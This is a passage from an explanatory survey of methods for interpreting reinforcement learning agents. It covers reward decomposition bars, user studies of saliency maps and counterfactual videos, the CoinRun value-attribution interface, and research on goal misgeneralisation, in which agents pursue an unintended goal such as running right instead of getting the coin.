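| Long way minus shortcut | −1.0 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +1.0 |

The robot goes the long way only because it predicts fewer collisions there. As the bottom row shows, the other two components favour the shortcut. A designer who saw only the route might think the energy penalty was too small and double it. If the other predictions stayed the same, the totals would become 3.0 for the shortcut and 2.5 for the long way. The robot would then take the shortcut, where it predicts far more collisions.

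Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. Because this would be a lot to read with ten or more reward types, they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the choice. A program first adds up the chosen action's disadvantages, which for the robot come to 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5. It then takes the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds this total. Here, the 3.5 for collisions is enough alone. A second short list contains the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary, in this case only energy, the larger of the two disadvantages.

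In Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket has to land on a pad. It gets 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing. It also gets shaping rewards, which are small extra rewards that guide learning, such as points for being closer to the pad. Reward bars showed that the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined the agent's choices, even close to the ground, where the crash penalty would be expected to matter most. Designers need to know this because an agent that lands well to earn shaping rewards may behave differently when those rewards conflict with landing.

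The bars also exposed an error in training. One agent predicted large positive rewards of types that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive values early on, and later updates amplified them. A wrong sign in one component would be very hard to notice in the total Q-value. These examples are close to a designer's work, but the people who found the problems had built the tool themselves.

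Researchers can compute a saliency map for a finished agent, whereas reward bars normally require the agent to learn a separate prediction for each type of reward. Someone also has to choose the types. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to do this. The model receives the code of an existing reward function and a short description of the system, and returns new code that names each component and lists it separately.

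### Fourteen decisions by a tank

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both views on people with no training in AI. Commercial strategy games offer far too many actions for a controlled experiment, so the researchers built a small game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision it must attack the object in one of them. The objects are friendly or enemy forts, towns, cities and tanks. The agent gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when it or its friends lose health. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, and the round ends when it dies.

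The agent had six reward types, for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. With four possible actions, there were 24 bars, one for each pairing of action and reward type. The saliency maps were made by changing one property of an object, such as its health or its side, and measuring how much a Q-value changed.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Half studied engineering, and 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 31. The control group saw only the map and the score. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars, and the fourth also saw both.

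Each session lasted two hours and began with a 20-minute tutorial. At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the map, predicted which object the agent would attack and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's action and the explanation for their group, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, published the full scoring scheme for these descriptions. A participant could earn 100 points by mentioning the main facts about the agent:

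| What the description includes | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent acts consistently | 25 |
| It tries to maximise its score | 25 |
| It attacks enemies rather than friends | 25 |
| It prefers large objects to small ones | 12.5 |
| It prefers objects with more health | 12.5 |

Subtler observations earned 5 or 10 extra points. Participants lost 15 points for misidentifying the agent's objective or for thinking that it tried to preserve itself, and usually 5 for smaller mistakes. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers and agreed on about 90% of the codes. One of them then scored the rest.

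### What people understood

The researchers made three main comparisons of the scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the views made no difference:

| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both views against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

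Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group. Judging by the published variances, the average difference was about 23 points, while scores within each group typically varied by about 31 points. The reward bars also made a significant difference and the saliency maps a marginal one, but both of these comparisons include the people who saw both views, so neither measures the effect of one view alone.

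Some of the advantage of the reward bars may come from how the tutorial described them, as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". People earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 who said this had seen the bars. Those 36 may have worked it out by comparing bars over 14 decisions, or they may have remembered the tutorial's description.

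Experience with strategy games mattered less for people who had reward bars. The correlation between gaming experience and score was 0.44 in the control group, 0.31 with saliency maps alone, −0.02 with reward bars alone, and −0.19 with both. Experienced players could apparently work out much from the game map alone, and the bars may have given newcomers some of the same understanding.

### An exaggerated fear and a change near death

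The descriptions also showed that the two views helped people notice different things. Anderson and colleagues found an error in the agent's predictions that they call "paranoia". The agent never attacked a friend unless it had no other choice, yet for many attacks on enemies, the bars for harm to friends were strongly negative, as if the agent expected to harm its allies later. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars. Only half of all participants had seen the bars, so this would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand. The saliency map could hardly have revealed the error, because the agent never did what it was predicting.

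The cause was the learning algorithm, a version of SARSA, which learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including its random exploratory actions. Even late in training, the agent took a random action at one decision in ten, so on a map with two friends and two enemies it would attack a friend at random about once in 20 decisions. The random actions stopped after training, but the predictions still included their negative effect on reward. The researchers had to examine the algorithm to explain what the participants had noticed.

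Another 15 participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. It tended to attack recklessly then, since it would lose nothing more after dying. Ten of the 15 had seen saliency maps. This is weaker evidence than the result for the exaggerated fear, because an imbalance at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The change is also visible in the agent's actions, and the other five noticed it without the maps.

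Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the choice of learning algorithm can distort reward bars in more than one way. After each step, an algorithm moves the component for reward type c towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of that type, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action in that state. The algorithms differ in which a′ they use:

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | What the bars predict |
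|---|---|---|
| Decomposed SARSA | The one the agent takes next, even if it is random | Rewards for an agent that still explores |
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The best one for that reward type alone | Rewards if each type had its own agent |
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The best one for the total | Rewards for the agent's actual policy |

HRA can produce bars that contradict each other. In a small grid with gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. It did this because taking the treasure would end the episode, while its bars for every other action predicted both the treasure and some gold. Each component's prediction was made as if the agent would go for that component's reward next.

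Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that every component in drQ converges to its correct value when the environment is small enough to store the values in a table. Reducing the random actions in SARSA would not solve its problem, because the agent has to try actions it doesn't prefer in order to predict their rewards accurately. A designer who sees a surprising bar therefore needs to know which algorithm produced it. In Anderson's game, a designer who trusted the bars might have added a penalty for attacking friends, although the trained agent already avoided attacking them.

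### When more information made prediction worse

The group shown both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent best but did not consistently predict its actions best. At three of the 14 decisions, this group had the lowest accuracy of the four groups and the control group had the highest. At one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and a participant in the control group predicted this for that reason. A participant shown both views tried to combine the agent's own health, the side each object was on and a preference for healthy enemies that they thought the agent had, and chose the wrong quadrant.

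At four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. Reward bars were most useful when an enemy tank was on the map. Many people expected the agent to attack the tank to protect a friendly city, but the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy. The bars may have helped by showing that none of the six reward types was for tanks. At the hardest of these decisions, 13 of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen the bars.

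At two decisions the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and no group predicted its choice better than the 25% expected from guessing. Everyone in the group with only reward bars got one of these wrong. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. No group became more accurate over the session.

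The written reasons suggest one way the bars could mislead. People who had seen the bars often tried to predict the next set and worked out the action from that, more than three times on average, compared with once in the saliency group. People who saw only the bars also mentioned the current map in fewer decisions than the control group did (9.1 compared with 11.6). A display that takes attention away from the map can make it harder to notice simple facts, such as which enemy is weakest.

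Participants needed more time and effort to use the extra information. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups together. At every decision, showing both views added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007).

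Some of this extra load may come from how the researchers presented the saliency maps. People in the saliency group saw one row of maps, for the action the agent chose, while people with both views could look at four rows. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of combining two kinds of view from the effect of showing more saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people call up an explanation when they need it.

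Marking each prediction as right or wrong may also hide some differences. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that this treats all mistakes alike. Someone who names the agent's close second choice gets the same zero as someone who names the action it values least. Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit based on the agent's values for the actions. Partial credit would matter even more in games with many possible actions, where almost nobody predicts the exact one.

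### Reward bars with selected moments

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so a designer has to choose which decisions to look at. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that summarises an agent's behaviour by choosing states in which its action makes a large difference to its Q-values.

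The researchers recruited people online and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and two saw moments picked at random from the agent's behaviour. In each pair, one group also saw reward bars. After screening, the results covered 127 people for a driving simulation and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The driving agents earned different rewards for speed, changing lanes and using the right-hand lane. The Ms. Pac-Man agents gave different weights to ordinary pills, power pills, ghosts and dying. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent gave more weight to, or that it weighted both equally.

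Reward bars improved the answers in both environments, whether they were added to random moments (p = 0.014 in the driving simulation, p < 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man) or to HIGHLIGHTS moments (p = 0.018 and p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS itself helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only without bars. For people who had bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues also looked at two agents with preferences that were hard to tell apart. One driving agent got 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. The other agent played Ms. Pac-Man and valued ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. The table gives the share of correct answers:

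| What people saw | Driving agent | Ms. Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random moments and reward bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments and reward bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

For the driving agent, the combination gave the best result, though the margins of error for the two groups with bars overlap. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent, adding bars to the HIGHLIGHTS moments made almost no difference. No group did better on that agent than guessing, which would be right a third of the time because there were three possible answers.

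The comparison has other limits. People without bars watched short videos, while people with bars saw still images, because the bars apply to a single moment. The bars evidently made up for the missing motion, but the experiment didn't test bars with video. The task also suited the bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because participants were asked about reward types, which the bars show directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had even used the agents' Q-values, along with their actions, to decide the correct answers.

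Their agents also used HRA. Septon and colleagues argue that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making, which is correct in that the agent adds them up to choose its action. They also checked that an HRA agent earned about as much reward in the driving simulation as an ordinary one, but a good score doesn't guarantee that each bar accurately forecasts the reward the agent will receive.

### Reward bars with counterfactual videos

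Reward bars show the predicted rewards for an action the agent rejected, but not what would happen after it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows this in a video. At a chosen moment, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its normal policy for seven more steps. The video shows the agent's real path and the alternative together, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone.

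Many alternatives look almost the same as the real path, because a car that changes lanes can simply change back. COViz therefore compares the agent's value estimates at the end of the two paths:

Importance = |V(end of the real path) − V(end of the alternative)|

It then shows the moments with the largest difference. The researchers had also tried choosing moments by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, but in this simulation the agent then usually returned immediately to its original path.

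They ran two online studies with three driving agents, again asking which of two reward types each agent cared about more. In the first, 115 people saw one kind of explanation throughout. In the second, 49 people saw a different kind for each agent. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| What people saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of selected moments only | 0.31 | not tested |
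| Counterfactual videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, reward bars and saliency maps together were significantly better than either alone, and the two single views did not differ significantly. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, after practising with both of its parts, but the first study had no such order effect and gave nearly the same result. The combination also did best in a further experiment with randomly chosen moments. When those moments revealed little about the agent, either view alone was less useful than random guessing.

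The videos may not account for all of this improvement. People who saw reward bars alone got them only for the action the agent chose, while the combined version also showed bars for the alternative action. The extra bars allow the kind of comparison in the delivery robot example, and they might have helped even without a video. A group with bars for both actions and no video would have shown whether they did.

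These results look more favourable to combined views than those of Anderson and colleagues, but participants saw very different amounts of information. Anderson and colleagues gave theirs limited time to study 24 bars and up to four rows of saliency maps. In the COViz studies, people saw one video and bars for three reward types, and they could go back to the explanations while answering. The tasks also differed. Naming what an agent prefers is closer to describing the agent than to predicting its next action. In the strategy game, the combined view helped much more with descriptions than with predictions.

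In the second COViz study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the videos alone first and 26 ranked the combination last, although the combination had led to the most correct answers. One participant called it "too confusing". Ratings of confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the views in either study. Septon and colleagues likewise found that reward bars improved people's answers but not their ratings.

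## Value estimates and object detectors in a CoinRun agent

The video game CoinRun has only one type of reward, so splitting a value estimate by reward type doesn't help. The player starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and receives a fixed reward for touching the coin at the right end. In 2020, a team at OpenAI built an interface that instead splits a CoinRun agent's value estimate by the objects on the screen, and tested part of it by editing the network. Later, other researchers moved the coin and found that the value estimate can be a poor guide to what such an agent pursues.

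### From the value estimate to the objects behind it

CoinRun shows its levels from the side, so the plain view of the agent is a video of a small figure running and jumping. A program generates each level at random, which keeps the agent from memorising a few routes. At each step, the agent receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels and has no memory of earlier ones. A single image can't show motion, so two small squares in the corner indicate the agent's speed by their shade.

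The agent has an actor, which gives a probability for each of nine actions, and a critic, which estimates value. The value estimate is unusually easy to interpret because the coin is the only reward. It is the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced slightly for each remaining step, so the team reports it as a percentage.

The interface plays back an episode frame by frame. Beside each frame, it shows what raises the value estimate ("good news") and what lowers it ("bad news"), with a different colour for each type of object. Producing this display takes three steps.

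The first step is attribution, which calculates how much each part of a hidden layer contributes to the value estimate. A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of the network. The team used the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that are high wherever a certain visual pattern occurs in the image. Let A(x) be all the numbers in this layer for an image x, and let F be the rest of the network up to the value output, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

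A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where the multiplication runs number by number. This method, called integrated gradients, raises the whole layer gradually from zero to its actual state and averages how strongly the value responds to each number along the way. The contributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference from the value the network would give if the layer were all zeros.

The averaging matters because a network's response can level off. Suppose a coin channel raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9 as its activation goes from 0 to 1, and further activation has no effect. If the activation is 2, the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map would show no contribution from the coin. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.2, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 0.4, the coin's full contribution.

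The second step groups these contributions. The team took a few thousand frames and made a table X, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each of the 32 channels. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

X ≈ W × H

H lists a few typical combinations of channels, and W records how strongly each combination is present at each position. Contributions to the value can be negative, so the team first separated the positive and negative parts. Most of the combinations consisted largely of a single channel.

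In the third step, the team looked up the image patches that activated each combination most strongly and labelled them by hand. One version had four of these combinations, or object detectors. The first responded to buzzsaws, the second to coins, the third to enemies moving left, and the fourth to the agent itself or enemies moving right.

Unlike the blur-based saliency maps of Atari agents, this display names the type of object and shows whether it raises or lowers the value estimate, though not always correctly. In one frame, the buzzsaw detector raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. The team's best guess is that this happens when several things tend to appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or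 add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The value estimate is the same either way, but the display looks quite different.

### A hidden buzzsaw and two false detections

The agent failed on about one level in 200, and the team examined several of these failures step by step. In one, the agent was in mid-air when a moving enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent moved too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw came back into view, the agent could no longer avoid it.

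Someone watching the video remembers the buzzsaw, so the jump looks careless. The agent has no memory, so it had no information about the buzzsaw while the enemy was hiding it. A designer who understands this might give the agent a memory rather than add a penalty for hitting buzzsaws, which would not supply the missing information. However, the team picked its examples by hand, and unlucky random actions also contributed to many failures, so the examples don't show how common this cause is.

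Some errors in the value estimate have no effect on behaviour, and studying failures won't reveal them. The team searched for these by looking for steps where things turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. The basic measure of this is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

which is the reward plus the discounted new estimate, minus the old estimate. The team used an extended version, generalised advantage estimation, which also adds the δ of later steps, with weights that shrink by about 5% per step.

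The search turned up two cases that the team calls hallucinations. In the first, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step. The agent's own figure, grey-blue in that level and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw detector. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the effect came from the agent's figure.

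In the second case, δ is about 0.999 × 0.85 − 0.94 = −0.09 when the estimate falls and about +0.09 when it recovers. A program can easily find such values among thousands of ordinary frames, and the interface then shows which object caused the change. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did, so a designer watching the video would have had no reason to stop at those frames.

The explanation of the second case is less certain than it looks. Most of the detectors had both large positive and large negative contributions in that frame, and the team had no good explanation for this. In unusual frames like this one, a significant part of the attribution also often falls outside all the detectors.

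### Testing the detectors by removing them

If the network really uses a detector to avoid buzzsaws, then removing that detector should make the agent run into buzzsaws and change little else. Let v be the combination of channels that makes up the detector. The team multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v before the next layer can use it. As most detectors were nearly a single channel, this is almost the same as disconnecting that channel. They edited the network once for buzzsaws and once for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by what it hit:

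| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw detector | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the detector for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Without the buzzsaw detector, the agent failed on buzzsaws about 34 times as often, and its other failures barely changed. The second edit also led to more collisions with enemies moving right. This may be because enemies can turn round, so an enemy that was moving right when the agent met it could have been moving left shortly before.

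This is much better evidence than a plausible reading of a heat map. It also shows that the actor depends on these detectors, although the team selected them for their effect on the critic's estimate.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit caused only about two fifths as many extra failures as true invisibility. Repeating the edit raised this to around half at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface doesn't display.

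*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes the same problem in a network that looks for cheese in a maze. The researchers identified 11 channels that track the cheese and edited them to send the agent to a square of their choice. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the normalised probability that the agent would take the path to that square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so they had not found everything in the network that responds to cheese, and a display of detectors is therefore best read as a partial list.

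The OpenAI team reported no such edit for the coin detector. Its display showed that coins raised the value estimate, but nobody had tested whether the agent would steer towards a coin.

### Readable detectors need varied training

The team also found that training on many random levels was essential for getting readable detectors at all. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then independently rated eight features of each agent by whether the feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, over both researchers:

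| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so a designer who watched only those levels would have seen no difference between the agents. On the value chart, however, the estimate for an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly over the whole level. The team took this as a sign that the agent had memorised how many steps were left, and the features it used for this responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

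The team had trained these agents to test its diversity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network usually develops readable features at one level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training levels vary enough in that respect. With little variety, a network can do well by memorising, without general features. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game, and the readable features were indeed object detectors. Earlier layers seemed to store particular patterns of colour, and later ones mixed several objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

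The ratings support the hypothesis, but the team still calls it "highly unproven". The two raters were members of the team, so the ratings don't show how a designer new to the interface would interpret it. The raters did not know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smooth the value chart was. The team also stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear, which biases the results towards that trend. When the team retrained an agent with randomly generated graphics, hoping to make its low-level features readable too, they saw no noticeable improvement in the method they were trying.

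### Moving the coin

The coin is at the right end of every training level, no matter how many levels there are. An agent can collect it by reaching the end, whether or not the coin influences where the agent goes. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested whether the coin had this influence by moving it. They trained an agent on 100,000 normal levels for 200 million steps, then ran it on new levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

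The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it. In a 2022 version of the work, the researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designer rewarded. They use "goal" to mean a description that helps to predict what the agent does, and do not assume that the network contains an explicit goal.

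The reward was correct, so a designer who checks the reward code will find nothing wrong. The fault is in the training levels, where "get the coin" and "get to the end" lead to the same behaviour. A maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training had the same fault. In another maze, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, but keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although they had no use for half of the keys.

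A success rate can make this failure hard to notice. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned to look for coins. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

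*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), by two members of the group that moved the coin, reports that the published OpenAI agent also ignored the coin in the group's altered levels, touching it only by accident. This agent had a clearly readable coin detector, and coins raised its value estimate in normal levels, but it did not go after them.

### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

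The critic might have valued the coin while the actor ignored it, or both might have ignored it. jbkjr and Langosco tested this by applying the OpenAI team's tools to levels with a moved coin. The coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. One detector responded to coins in normal levels, but in the altered levels several detectors responded to coins along with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

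They called the result for the detectors somewhat inconclusive, and Jacob Hilton, who led the OpenAI work, explained in a comment why it needed more checks. The OpenAI agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from a later version in Procgen, a collection of 16 games with randomly generated levels. That version lacks the squares that show the agent's speed, so more than the coin's position had changed. They had also used the altered levels both to choose the detectors and to measure their contributions, so a coin detector with a weak effect could have been missing from the display but still present in the network.

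A simple chart of the value estimate over one episode was clearer. The estimate may have reacted slightly to the coin, but it rose far more when the right wall came into view.

The 2022 version of the work by Koch and colleagues examines their own agent. It differs from the OpenAI team's in several ways, so the detectors found in one network may not exist in the other:

| | OpenAI team | Koch and colleagues |
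|---|---|---|
| Game | Original CoinRun | Procgen version |
| Network | Five plain convolutional layers, chosen to be easier to read | Residual network based on the IMPALA design |
| Training | About 2 billion steps | 200 million steps |

In gradient maps of the critic's output, the end wall was prominent, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws were only occasionally so. The researchers looked only at the size of each contribution because it was hard to interpret whether a contribution was positive or negative. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. They also compared value estimates with and without a coin, in a sample of 950, and found that the critic gave its highest values at the end wall.

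This suggests that the agent's goal is to reach the wall. But "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" also lead to the same behaviour in every normal level, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The possible goals lead to different behaviour:

| Goal | Normal level | Coin moved | Wall the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
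| Reach the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes through the wall |

The agent went through the wall in all 114 trials. Its critic's value estimate was highest at the wall, while its actor kept moving the agent right.

Training can produce this mismatch because the two outputs learn different things. The critic learns to predict the return, and in training the coin was always close when the end wall was in view. The actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic predicted, and in a normal level those are mostly moves to the right. No training level had anything beyond the wall, so the actor would not have been discouraged from continuing past it. After training, the actor chooses its actions without the critic's estimate.

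A value display therefore shows what the critic predicts, which may differ from what the actor pursues. This is less of a problem for agents that take the action with the highest Q-value. In an actor-critic agent, the designer needs separate evidence about the actor, which can come from testing the agent on altered levels or examining its internal state. Researchers have found plans in the internal state of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

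### Why predicting and acting need different information

The CoinRun result concerns one game, but there is a more general reason to expect such differences. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and earns a reward for each one it correctly accepts or rejects. If the agent always decides correctly, the value depends on how many parts are left, so the critic needs to represent that number, while the actor needs to represent whether the current part is defective.

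The researchers then trained agents on the Procgen games. In some, the actor and critic shared most of their network, and in others each had its own. They measured how much information the network's features contained about four things. The table shows the change when an agent trained with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, had separate networks instead of a shared one:

| What the features reveal | Actor's network | Critic's network |
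|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments directly follow each other | −96% | +324% |

The critic's network specialised in the course of the episode and the identity of the level, while the actor's specialised in actions. The actor's features also contained more information about value than before, even though nobody trained them to predict it. Garcin and colleagues think this is because the critic influences which situations the agent gets into during training, so the agent's observations contain more information about value.

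These figures can't directly explain the agent that passed through the wall, because its actor and critic shared most of their network. But they suggest that a designer should make separate maps for the actor's and critic's outputs. In the assembly line example, a map for the critic could rightly highlight the number of parts still to come, which is irrelevant to whether to accept the current one.

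### How many levels have to reveal the goal

A natural remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, then tested them with the coin always in a random place. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent went to the end of the level without getting it. A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco noted that moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also pointed out that the agents died or got stuck more often, which the researchers had not explained.

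In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) say that the 2% prevented the failure, which is a stronger claim than saying it cut the failure to a third. They found that the necessary share of revealing levels varies a lot. About 1% was enough in one of their mazes, while ordinary training needed about 10% in two others.

Their theory shows why a small share of levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the right one can fail to teach the agent the right goal. Suppose these levels make up a fraction α of the training levels, and the return in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. If α is 0.02, its average return is at most 0.02 below the best possible, a gap that a designer could easily miss on a chart of training progress.

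Regret, the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets, shows the same loss. It is high in exactly those levels where pursuing the wrong goal greatly reduces the return. In one maze, training programs that favour levels with high regret prevented the failure when 1% of levels were revealing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. However, the best possible return is often unknown. In the maze with keys and chests, one program that estimated it from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training.

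Abdel Sadek and colleagues also drew a map that shows the agent's goal more directly than a map of the critic's values does. They kept a maze's walls and starting point fixed, put the cheese in a different place in each of 122 levels, and coloured each square by the return the agent got when the cheese was there. If the agent always goes to the corner, only the squares in the corner and along its route will show a high return. This is still an overhead view, but each square shows the result of a separate test.

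Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used another simple test, which was to let the agent choose. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They summarised the results by giving every object a score s, so that

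probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When A's score is 2 higher, the agent chooses A about 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. A bar chart of 24 scores, one per object, could therefore fairly summarise all 276 tests for a designer.

The scores also showed that the first stage of training still influenced the agents after the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common. A designer who knows only the most recent reward may therefore be surprised by what an agent goes after. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but the designer has to test each agent. When Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it went for the star.

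Armstrong and colleagues let a person choose the agent's goal during training. Their proprietary algorithm compared normal levels with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end. It then showed a person an image of a high-scoring situation for each reward, and the person picked the one that showed the intended goal. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The two images made the choice obvious, and the researchers did not test how well people would choose between goals that are harder to tell apart.

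## Memory in a navigation agent and plans in a Sokoban agent

The CoinRun agent has no memory, so anything it responds to must be in the current image. Many other agents carry a set of numbers from one step to the next. DRLViz, an interface from 2019, draws these numbers as a timeline. A later study translates the numbers carried by an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban into arrows on the board, so the overhead view also shows information from inside the agent.

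### Why the current image is not enough

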